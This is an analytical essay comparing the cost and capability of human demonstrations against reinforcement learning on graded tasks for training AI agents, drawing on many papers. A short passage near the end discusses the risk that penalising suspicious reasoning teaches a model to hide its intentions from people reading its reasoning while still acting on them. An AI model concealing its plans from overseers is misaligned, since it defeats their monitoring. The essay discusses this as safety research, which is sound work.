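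## The cost per successful trajectory across the cases

A fair comparison of these cases is between the price of one expert demonstration and the cost per success on a graded task. The cost per success is the task's total cost, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes it produces.

### The two costs

A human demonstration costs

$$C_{\text{demo}}=hw+v,$$

where *h* is the number of hours, *w* is the hourly wage and *v* is the cost of checking and preparing the recording. If a software engineer works for four hours at $120 an hour and checking costs $20, the demonstration costs $500.

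The cost of a success on a graded task is

$$C_{\text{success}}=\frac{P+E+G}{Np}.$$

*P* is the price of the task, including any repairs to its grader. *E* is the task's share of the environment, and *G* is the cost of computing and grading all the rollouts. *N* is the number of rollouts over every training run that uses the task, and *p* is the pass rate, so *Np* is the number of successes. A success costs less than a demonstration when

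$$p>\frac{P+E+G}{N\,C_{\text{demo}}}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even pass rate, the cost of one rollout divided by the cost of one demonstration. Running more rollouts lowers *P* and *E* per rollout, but each rollout adds its own computing to *G*.

### Mechanize's estimate of the computing cost

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated *G* for the environment company Mechanize in August 2025. They started from the price of xAI's Grok 4, then $15 per million output tokens. They treated this selling price as the real cost because a company that trains on its processors cannot sell the same computing to customers.

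They then needed the length of a rollout. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task produces about 20,000 tokens. In Mechanize's experience, the tasks that leading developers trained on already averaged about 100,000, and Epoch AI had observed that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year. Looking one year ahead, Erdil and colleagues assumed 500,000 tokens. A rollout of that length costs $7.50, and a group of 64 costs

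$$\frac{500{,}000\times\$15\times 64}{1{,}000{,}000}=\$480.$$

If developers use each task in five training runs, each task needs 320 rollouts, and the compute costs $2,400. At the 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens per rollout, the compute costs $480, which fits the view that paying much less than about $500 for a task was already inefficient.

Mechanize, which sells environments and so has a commercial interest in the argument, predicted that within about a year AI laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task, because a bad task wastes the computing spent on it. Some months later, Barber and Denain heard lower prices, mostly $200 to $2,000. Expensive computing does make a bad task more costly, but it doesn't follow that a developer should spend about as much on the task as on the computing. That depends on how much better a $2,000 task is than a $200 one.

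A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the computing cost for a hard software engineering task at only $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Its author agreed with the direction of Mechanize's argument but said it overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more, because developers train on many smaller tasks and their computing costs are perhaps a third of what they charge customers. Buying more processors quickly is also easier than finding more good environments quickly.

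A reader of the same blog objected that $10 to $1,000 was 10 to 100 times too low, because a run might need 10,000 rollouts (100 steps with about 100 rollouts each). The 10,000 figure probably fits a whole training run better than a single task, because each step normally draws on many tasks and a model would stop learning from most tasks long before its ten-thousandth attempt.

### A long coding task

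Suppose a developer buys a long coding task for $2,000. Setting up a code repository costs little, so *E* is close to zero. Mechanize's $2,400 of computing brings the total to $4,400, or $13.75 for each of the 320 rollouts. To break even with the engineer's $500 demonstration, the pass rate must be 2.75%, or nine successes in 320 attempts.

At a pass rate of 20%, each success costs about $69. Pass rates usually rise during training. If this one climbed steadily from 5% to 70%, it would average 37.5%, and each success would cost about $37. The demonstration would then cost more than 13 times as much as a success.

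Token prices have changed since Mechanize's estimate. xAI's *grok-4.6* page lists a successor to Grok 4 at $6 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $10 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $40. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $40, down from $50 for the previous version. The table changes only the token price in the example.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | One rollout | 320 rollouts | Break-even pass rate |
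|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | $15 | $7.50 | $2,400 | 2.75% |
| Grok 4.6 | $6 | $3.00 | $960 | 1.85% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $5.00 | $1,600 | 2.25% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $20.00 | $6,400 | 5.25% |

The Grok 4.6 row is approximate, because xAI charges a different rate for requests longer than 200,000 tokens. The cost in the $40 row is probably too high, because Mechanize's method prices the whole transcript as output, although much of it is files and test results that the agent reads. With the mix of input and output that Shen and colleagues measured in coding trajectories, a 500,000-token transcript would cost about $10 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, including the agent's rereading of earlier text. The break-even pass rate would then be 3.3%. OpenAI also lists GPT-6.2 Astra at half price for some kinds of processing, another sign that the standard price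 is well above the cost of computing.

On any of these prices, an agent that solves the task one time in ten produces successes for much less than an engineer does.

### A short office task

An office task that takes a person six minutes gives the opposite result. Suppose the task costs $200 and runs in a $20,000 website replica shared by 200 tasks, which adds $100 per task. A rollout of 20,000 tokens costs $0.30 at Grok 4's old price, so 320 rollouts cost $96. The total is $396, or about $1.24 per rollout. OpenCUA's recordings cost $1.41 each with model-written reasoning, so a successful rollout costs less than a recording only if more than about 88% of the rollouts pass.

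An agent learns little from a task it already passes so often. At a 70% pass rate, where one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would drop the task, a success still costs $1.77, and at 50% it costs $2.48.

Cheaper computing would make little difference, because the task and its share of the replica make up three-quarters of the total cost. Even with free computing, the break-even pass rate would be 66%. If computing cost $40 per million tokens, a rollout would cost $1.74, more than a recording even if every attempt passed. A developer who could buy recordings at OpenCUA's price would therefore need a reason other than cheap successes to buy this task.

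### How reuse and wages move the threshold

Both examples assume 320 rollouts and a particular wage. The next table varies both numbers and uses Grok 4's old token price throughout. At $50 an hour, the coding demonstration costs $220 and the six-minute office recording costs $5.60, including $0.60 for model-written reasoning.

| Task and demonstration | 64 rollouts | 320 rollouts | 1,280 rollouts | Unlimited rollouts |
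|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, $120 an hour | 7.8% | 2.75% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Coding, $50 an hour | 17.6% | 6.25% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Office, $8.84 an hour | Never | 88% | 38% | 21% |
| Office, $50 an hour | 89% | 22% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

Reuse helps the office task most, because most of its cost is fixed. The task cannot match OpenCUA's price at any pass rate when it is used in only one training run, but it does so at a pass rate of 38% when it is used in 20. The coding task gains much less after the first five runs, since by then computing accounts for more than half of its cost. Even with unlimited reuse, the pass rate needed to match the price of a demonstration falls only to the computing cost of one rollout divided by that price.

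In practice, reuse is limited because each new model tends to start with a higher pass rate than the last, so a task that was useful for five runs may be too easy for the sixth. Replicas may last longer. If a developer ran 1,000 tasks in the $20,000 replica over several years, each task's share of the cost would fall from $100 to $20, and the break-even pass rate would fall from 88% to 70%. A $300,000 copy of a product like Slack, spread over 200 tasks, would cost $1,500 per task and raise the cost of each rollout to $5.61, four times as much as a recording.

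Wages matter just as much. Paying $50 an hour instead of $8.84 cuts the office task's threshold from 88% to 22%, and a task that takes twice as long to demonstrate has about half the threshold. Graded tasks therefore compare best with demonstrations when the work is slow and needs highly paid people, provided the model's attempts don't become expensive at the same rate.

They do for research. The next table applies the formula to the other kinds of work with available prices. The human wage is $50 an hour for the planted bug, $120 for the research paper and about $54 for the professional task.

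| Work | Demonstration | Cost per rollout | Break-even pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a planted bug, attempts by GLM-5.1 | $50 | $0.43 | 0.9% |
| Long commissioned coding task | $500 | $13.75 | 2.75% |
| Replicating a research paper, 16 attempts by o1 | $5,760 | $766 | 13% |
| Professional task from GDPval, graded by a person | $361 | Over $86 | Over 24% |
| Short commissioned office task | $1.41 | $1.24 | 88% |

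The planted bug costs seven cents, which adds almost nothing to the cost of each rollout when many rollouts use the same bug. GLM-5.1 resolved real issues in 23% of its attempts, far above the 0.9% required here.

The research figure combines a $4,800 rubric with $466 for each graded attempt. Even with 320 attempts, the threshold would fall only to about 8%, because the rubric would be a small part of the total cost. Success here means matching the average score of the best human attempts, which met 41.4% of the criteria, rather than completing the replication.

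For the GDPval task, $86 covers only an expert's review of one attempt. The task and the computing would cost extra, and reusing the task would not reduce the reviewer's fee. Replacing the reviewer with a model would lower the threshold, but the rewards would include the model's grading errors.

### Why a success is not a unit of learning

These thresholds are valid only if every successful trajectory is equally useful, whoever produced it, and often that isn't true. If the coding task yields 64 successes, they all solve the same problem, whereas 64 demonstrations could each solve a different one. Yang and colleagues set a limit of three for imitation. If only three of the 64 successes were worth having, each would cost about $1,470, nearly three times the price of the engineer's demonstration.

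Counting only successes can also undervalue RL, which learns from failures as well. A developer who uses the rollouts only as examples to copy loses the information from the failures.

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) compared training on demonstrations with RL on one benchmark. Training on 1,200 correct demonstrations brought the model to 78.5% on the harder questions. Fifteen steps of RL from the same starting model, using DeepSeek's method of comparing attempts, raised its score only from 31.1% to 31.4%. The model already answered nearly a third of those questions correctly before RL, so a complete lack of successes probably doesn't explain the small gain.

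However, fifteen steps is a very short run, and DeepSeek used thousands. Sagtani and Garg next ran 60 steps of RL on the model that had already learned from the demonstrations. Its score rose by 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of questions, too little to distinguish from chance, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining mistakes were the same in every attempt, so RL had few differences to learn from. The experiment shows how much demonstrations can teach when they cover the test well, but it is weaker evidence about long RL runs on varied tasks.

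A rollout may teach a model less than a demonstration partly because it provides less information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two kinds of training in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, so Ord estimates that a model gains about three bits per token for most of its pretraining. In RL, a pass-or-fail grader provides at most one bit for an entire rollout of 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens.

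The model gets the full bit only when it passes half the time. At other pass rates the result is easier to guess, and the average information per rollout is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At the coding task's break-even pass rate of 2.75%, each rollout's pass-or-fail result provides about 0.18 bits, so all 320 rollouts would provide about 58 bits for $4,400. If the engineer's demonstration contained 5,000 tokens of actions and notes, each as informative as ordinary text, it would provide 15,000 bits for $500.

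*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a model has to generate a rollout one token at a time, which uses processors much less efficiently than reading existing text. RL therefore costs more per token than training on existing text, and the model learns from only one score at the end of each rollout.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may not learn everything either method offers. A grader that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit, though perhaps only a few useful ones. The bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while much of the information in a text matters little, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The same would be true of many of the 15,000 bits in the engineer's demonstration, such as those recording which of two equally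 good names the engineer chose for a variable.

The last caveat matters a lot, since RL clearly works better than the raw count suggests. R1-Zero made large gains on AIME from little more than right-or-wrong scores, perhaps because a few well-targeted bits of information can change which of its existing habits a model relies on. Ord guesses that RL teaches narrow skills in depth but adds less general ability than pretraining did. If so, a developer would need separate tasks for many kinds of work, and the cost per successful trajectory would understate the cost of training a broadly capable agent.

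### Tasks that the model never solves

A demonstration costs the same however bad the model is at the task. The cost of a success from RL rises without limit as the pass rate approaches zero. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a success on the $2,000 coding task would cost $13,750, and most training runs would never produce one. The chance that a group of *n* rollouts contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

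With 64 rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 86% at a pass rate of 3%, 73% at 2% and 6% at 0.1%. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%.

The coding task's break-even pass rate of 2.75% happens to fall in the same range, so nearly every such task that RL can learn from will also produce successes for less than $500. If the pass rate is below the minimum, the developer can wait for a better model, buy an easier task that leads up to the hard one, or pay for a demonstration. If a second expert first solves the task to check that it is possible, recording their screen also provides the demonstration.

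A few such demonstrations may be enough. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* reports good results from adding 128 randomly chosen demonstrations to RL, which on some benchmarks matched methods that used the full set. Their influence has to fade during training because the model sees them many times and would otherwise memorise them. At $500 each, the 128 demonstrations would cost $64,000, about as much as 15 of the coding tasks including their computing. The method was designed for models that reason in text, so agents might need more demonstrations.

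Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, found an extreme version of the same problem with robots. They trained simulated robot arms on nine tasks with several stages, such as stacking three cubes or opening a drawer and putting something inside. RL from scratch had a success rate of 0.00%, even with a reward that tracked progress through each stage. The arms tended to get one detail right, such as the angle of the gripper, while drifting away from the object. Imitating demonstrations from a planning program reached 24.75%, and RL that made small corrections to the imitator's movements reached 82.03%. The demonstrations were therefore far more useful than the 24.75% suggests, because they gave RL a set of movements to improve.

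### Measured break-even points in robotics

Robotics researchers have also measured when an automated source of trajectories overtakes a human one. The following two papers test the pattern of a high fixed cost followed by cheap copies. They don't show when RL on graded tasks beats demonstrations, because in both papers the final robot controller learns by imitation, whether the demonstrations are human or automated.

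*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short video of a robot's workspace and a written instruction. The software builds a simulated copy of the workspace, plans the robot's movements there, varies the objects' positions and keeps the attempts that succeed. The alternative is teleoperation, in which a person guides the real robot through each demonstration.

If the automated method has a fixed cost *F*, and each demonstration costs *a* to generate and *b* to record by hand, the two methods have cost the same after

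$$n^{*}=\frac{F}{b-a}$$

demonstrations. For putting a block into a bowl, the software needed 36 minutes before it produced anything and caught up after 73 demonstrations. For placing a banana and a peach on a plate, it needed 95 minutes and caught up after 168. The formula implies that a generated demonstration saved about half a minute in each case. Most of the difference in *F* came from planning, which succeeded every time for the block but only 62% of the time for the longer fruit task.

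The break-even points are based on the number of demonstrations, not the skill a robot learns from them, and Sato and colleagues found that a generated demonstration was less useful than a teleoperated one. The generated movements included needless turns of the wrist. The better of two robot models put the block in the bowl 93.3% of the time after training on 1,000 generated demonstrations and 86.7% of the time after 100 teleoperated ones, a difference of one trial out of 15. On the fruit task, the weaker model succeeded 6.7% of the time with generated data and 26.7% with teleoperated data, and using more than 500 generated demonstrations didn't help.

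A generated demonstration also took about a tenth as long to make, but most of that saving disappears if a developer needs ten of them to replace one from a person. The main gain is in human time, because a machine generates the demonstrations and the person still provides only one video, one calibration and one instruction.

*SUN* compares the dollar cost of automated demonstrations with that of human teleoperation. Preparing a controller that could generate demonstrations took an average of about 13.6 hours on one processor, which cost $6.95 at $0.51 an hour. Wang and colleagues valued teleoperation at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. On average, the automated method became cheaper after 35 successful demonstrations, with a range of 16 to 57 across the nine tasks. The calculation covers wages and processor rent but not the work of designing the system.

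The automated method needed more demonstrations to match a human operator on time than on cost, because processor hours are cheap but still add to the total time. It overtook the operator on every task before 1,000 demonstrations, a number that earlier robotics work has used for a single task.

The prepared controller produced successful movement about 10.6 times as fast as a person, so its running cost was tiny compared with even the minimum wage. The break-even point is therefore almost inversely proportional to the operator's wage, and at $50 an hour it would come after about five demonstrations.

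## Whether cost or a capability ceiling moved developers away from imitation

For a long coding task, RL can produce a successful trajectory for much less than an engineer charges to record one. That could explain why developers moved towards RL, but a lower price is only part of the argument. In full, the economic explanation has three premises:

1. Demonstrations cost more than graded tasks for the same amount of learning.
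2. With enough demonstrations, imitation would have made agents just as competent.
3. Developers chose RL because it cost less.

If imitation could never have caught up, a developer who wanted the most capable agent would have needed RL whatever it cost.

The prices support the claim about cost for slow work by highly paid people, as long as a model sometimes succeeds at that work. They contradict it for everyday computer tasks, where few commissioned tasks can compete on price with a $1.41 recording. It is less clear whether a model learns as much from its own success as from a demonstration, as Sagtani and Garg's experiment suggested.

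### Small errors over a long task

An imitator learns from situations that the expert got into. Once it makes a mistake, it may face a situation that no demonstration covers, and there it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

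$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon.$$

Here *J*(π\*) is the expert's expected total cost over *T* steps and *J*(π) is the imitator's, where the cost of each step is at most 1. The error rate ε is how often the imitator chooses wrongly in situations the expert encounters. *T* is squared because a task twice as long has twice as many steps at which the first mistake can happen, and about twice as many later steps that the mistake can affect.

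Suppose an imitator chooses wrongly in 0.1% of familiar situations. The table compares an imitator that recovers from each mistake immediately with one that gets every step wrong after its first mistake.

| Steps in the task | Expected mistakes with immediate recovery | Expected mistakes with no recovery | Upper limit, *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
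| 100 | 0.10 | 4.9 | 10 |

Without recovery, making the task ten times as long produces about 89 times as many mistakes.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the learner attempt the task while data is being collected. The expert then gives the action they would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers together with the earlier data. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the learner's mistakes grow only in proportion to the task's length. But an expert must be available throughout this process, and correcting one 100-step attempt in each of ten rounds means judging 1,000 more steps. OpenCUA obtained some of the same information cheaply by leaving annotators' mistakes and corrections in the recordings, although a person's mistakes may differ from the model's.

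Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for length can disappear altogether. They analyse behaviour cloning (per-step imitation) with the same loss that language models use. Their simplest result has four conditions:

- The model can represent the expert's way of acting.
- It uses the same weights at every step, as language models do.
- The total reward has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for passing, however long the task is.
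- The expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where *R* is the maximum total reward, *n* is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of possible ways of acting that training chooses from. The length of the task does not appear.

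Suppose training chooses among a million possible settings of a model, using 10,000 demonstrations of a pass-or-fail task. With 95% confidence, the imitator's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 1,000. The older guarantee, leaving out a constant factor, allows a shortfall of about 17 points at 100 steps and gives no useful limit at 1,000. A real language model has far more than a million possible settings, so the example illustrates the formula and does not predict any agent's performance.

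The two results are compatible because only the first assumes a fixed error rate per step, which is 0.1% however long the task is. In the second, the imitator has at most a 1.4% chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the trajectory, which is about 0.014% per step over 100 steps and 0.0014% per step over 1,000. The rate per step can fall because a longer demonstration gives the shared weights more steps to learn from.

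People violate the last condition, since two programmers may fix the same bug differently. For pass-or-fail tasks, longer tasks still carry no penalty, but cutting the shortfall to a tenth can take 100 times as many demonstrations instead of ten times. If every step can also earn its own reward, the quadratic penalty for length can return. The first condition may fail too, for example when a person acts on a phone call that the recording doesn't include.

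Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that how far the imitators fell short of their experts stayed level or shrank slightly as the tasks got longer. The experts were RL-trained programs, which probably act more consistently than people do. The theory gives no general reason why imitation must fail on long tasks. But it measures how far an imitator falls below its expert, so it can't show whether an imitator could surpass its expert.

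### The argument that imitation stops at human level

In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, RL researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people produces competence at many tasks but "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics". They reason that new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human data. For example, a model trained on expert reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained physics in Newton's terms, and only experiments could have taken it further.

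"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then used reinforcement learning to generate 100 million more, with a proof checker confirming the results. This could be explained equally well by a shortage of human proofs or by a ceiling on what imitation can achieve. Paying mathematicians to write 100 million proofs would have cost $5 billion, assuming one hour per proof at $50 an hour, and nobody knows how capable a model trained to imitate those proofs would have been.

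Silver and Sutton also warn that high-quality human data is running out, but this is a problem of cost as long as developers can pay experts to produce more. Their examples from chess and Go are better evidence of a capability ceiling on imitation, because AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play. Those games have exact rules and a free, perfectly accurate way to score results, which most office work lacks.

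Silver and Sutton argue that RL also has a capability ceiling when people judge actions before seeing the results, because an agent cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. The myopic RL that Farquhar and colleagues tested has this limit by design. If Silver and Sutton are right, developers who want superhuman agents have a reason to avoid both imitation and myopic RL, which some safety researchers prefer.

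Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that pure imitation severely limits an AI's capability because a person keeps learning for weeks or years on a new problem, while an imitator's weights stay fixed after training. He proposes a test in which AlphaZero trains until it reaches a chess rating of 2500, which is grandmaster strength, and a second model receives the complete record of its improvement. He predicts that the second model could not continue the improvement to a rating of 3500 without changing its own weights.

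Critics answer that a model can write notes to itself and build on them, or that better imitation methods could copy how people learn as well as what they do. Nobody has run the AlphaZero test. Even if Byrnes is right, the argument does little to explain why developers chose RL, because an RL-trained model's weights also normally stay fixed in use. The argument matters more for Cohen and Hutter's safety case, because an imitator that keeps learning by some other method may stop resembling people. In Byrnes's example, a Pac-Man player that learned by imitating people who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if RL then rewarded it for points.

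### Imitation and RL on the same tasks

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on one version of a rule and tested it on another. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model used compass directions in training and left and right in the test.

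| Test with the new rule | Before further training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation scores are for single steps, so they don't reflect errors accumulating over a route. The SFT model probably learned to ignore the instruction stating the rule because none of its examples required using it. A developer buying demonstrations could vary the rule across them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the training data and tries to narrow it by filtering the examples. Chu and colleagues also had to use SFT before RL because the model otherwise did not produce answers in a stable format.

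In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained models with imitation and with RL on the same 200 questions. The agent could search a small set of paragraphs up to five times before answering. Some questions needed two unrelated searches, while others needed searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that director's nationality. The researchers counted how many of 100 test questions each model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

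| Test questions | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL widened what the agent could do on sequential questions, while imitation (SFT) narrowed it. The RL model solved nine of those questions that the SFT model never solved, and the SFT model solved one that the RL model never solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. The evidence that RL improved on the original model is weaker. The RL model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

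The imitation-trained model also had poor demonstrations. Zhai and colleagues assembled its 200 "expert" trajectories from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs mattered, not from recordings of people searching. RL made eight attempts at each question in each of ten passes, or about 16,000 in all, 80 for every trajectory used for imitation. The experiment shows that RL worked better than imitation with the same training questions, but it doesn't show how well imitation would have worked with 16,000 good demonstrations.

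### Does RL add abilities that the original model lacked?

RL also has a capability ceiling if it only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Across problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts.

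An RL-trained model can outperform the original model with one attempt per problem but do worse with many. Suppose the original model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model solves only the first.

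In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. They also checked whether the original model's correct answers were lucky guesses. It had solved 25 of the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

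In these experiments, the starting model limited what RL could achieve, but imitating a stronger model raised that limit. A model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts.

Several later experiments support Yue and colleagues on short reasoning problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts, although longer training could add modest reasoning ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished eight attempts at the problem and got them all wrong. It finds that RL mostly helps models finish within their length limit and answer more reliably. New knowledge was rare, even though this test can overcount it, since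 a model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

RL can still teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model never solved any of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reconciles such results by suggesting that RL makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may add abilities at the edge of what it can do.

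Yue and colleagues had suggested that agents interacting with an environment over many turns might gain more from RL. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, using tasks such as coding, database queries and crossing a frozen lake without falling through the ice. The RL-trained agents stayed ahead however many attempts each model had. But when Zhu and colleagues put both models in identical situations and scored the next action, the RL-trained agents did no better.

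| Measure | Coding | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the RL model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations just after an error where it acted better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks the RL model completed after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Tasks the original model completed after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |

RL mainly taught the agents to recover from mistakes, an ability Ross and Bagnell's imitator lacks. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole trajectories rose while the quality of single steps fell, which would have looked like a decline under a myopic objective. The RL agents' advantage also depended on having enough turns to correct mistakes. When few turns were allowed, it shrank and sometimes reversed. The comparison was with the model before RL, so it doesn't show whether demonstrations full of recoveries would have worked as well.

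In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues offer a reason why RL might outperform imitation even if imitation has no capability ceiling. Generating attempts creates no new information about what people want, so in principle a model could learn as much directly from the original data. But when checking an answer is easier than producing one, a model can learn a simple grader from limited data and then search for behaviour that satisfies it. Swamy and colleagues studied learned graders, but their explanation also fits coding, where the grader already exists. If they are right, RL should help less with professional work such as the tasks in GDPval, where reviewing an attempt takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task.

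Together these results only partly support the claim about equal competence. The theory allows imitation to approach the skill of the people it copies, and imitating a better model can take it further. There is little reason to expect human demonstrations alone to produce an agent that far exceeds people, and no experiment has used enough of them to show how close to human level an agent trained this way would get.

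### Other explanations for the move to RL

RL may have spread when pretrained models became good enough to succeed occasionally. If so, it should fail on weak models and arrive later in harder fields. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on smaller base models brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and the simulated robot arms in *SUN* succeeded only after copying demonstrations. Yue and colleagues' results also fit, since the original models could already solve nearly everything the RL models solved. This explains when RL became practical, but not why a developer who could use either method would prefer it.

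Developers may also have moved away from imitation because recordings of experts leave out their reasoning. If so, imitation should improve once the reasoning is added, and it did for Wang and colleagues, whose first model completed only 4.4% of tasks. But a model wrote OpenCUA's reasoning for about $0.60 per task, so missing reasoning can't explain why developers kept buying expensive graded tasks for computer use. It may matter more in mathematics and research, where experts' unrecorded checks and false starts are harder to reconstruct.

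Developers can also buy more processors faster than they can find and supervise more experts. If this explains the move away from imitation, spending on computing should far exceed spending on experts. It does at OpenAI, but that is weak evidence because much of the computing serves other purposes and graded tasks need experts too. Extra computing may also be a poor substitute for data. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* cites an estimate by Toby Ord that RL would need about a million times as much computing to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Silver and Sutton point to a different advantage: an agent's own attempts, unlike a fixed set of recordings, improve as the agent does.

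Some researchers had a safety reason for rewarding outcomes. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide its intentions while still acting on them. Rewarding only the result puts less pressure on the written reasoning, so people reading it are more likely to spot a bad plan. A *MONA* co-author recalls that many people at OpenAI preferred outcome rewards for this reason.

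Developers with that preference would grade answers and leave the reasoning alone, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. But DeepSeek gave other reasons for doing so, and later trained R1 on reasoning rewritten to be easier to read. OpenAI was choosing between two kinds of RL, one that grades each step and one that grades the result, so its choice explains little about the move away from demonstrations.

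The post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* makes the opposite safety argument, urging laboratories to keep training models mainly to predict human text. It argues that such training creates little pressure to exceed human ability and does not teach models to plan ahead, whereas RL rewards both. There is little sign that this view had much influence inside the laboratories. The same *MONA* author estimates that only five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees favoured grading each step for safety reasons. If so few people supported the safer methods, even a small advantage in cost or capability could have determined which method developers chose.

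### What developers said and what their choices suggest

Meta and DeepSeek both gave cost and a limit on imitation as reasons for using fewer human demonstrations, so their statements support neither explanation alone. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Jason Wei, who worked on OpenAI's Deep Research agent, describes a common view among researchers that imitation is useful until a model begins to succeed sometimes. On this view, the model should then learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from a person's and copying someone is a poor way to surpass them. Wei doesn't mention cost. The post is a personal reflection on how to live and does not represent OpenAI's position, but it shows that at least one researcher close to this work thought about the choice in terms of capability.

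The claim that cost moved the largest developers away from imitation rests mostly on inference from what they buy. Their purchases for office work fit this claim badly, because laboratories buy graded tasks even though recordings of short tasks are cheaper. They may have reasons beyond the price of a trajectory, such as expecting RL to teach recovery from errors or wanting tasks they can reuse with later models. In coding, cheap tests and a preference for capability both favour RL, so its use there is little evidence of which mattered more.

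### Giving up human demonstrations without giving up imitation

Developers who stopped relying on people often kept the per-step objective.

| Model or project | Human demonstrations after pretraining | Per-step imitation after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 27,540 written answers | Yes, followed by RL |
| R1-Zero | None | None |
| R1 | A small amount of edited or written material | Yes, mostly on model-generated examples, combined with RL |
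| Small models trained on R1's outputs | Almost none | Yes, with no RL of their own |
| OpenCUA | Most of the trajectories | Yes, with no RL |
| SERA | None, since a model generated the trajectories | Yes, with no RL |

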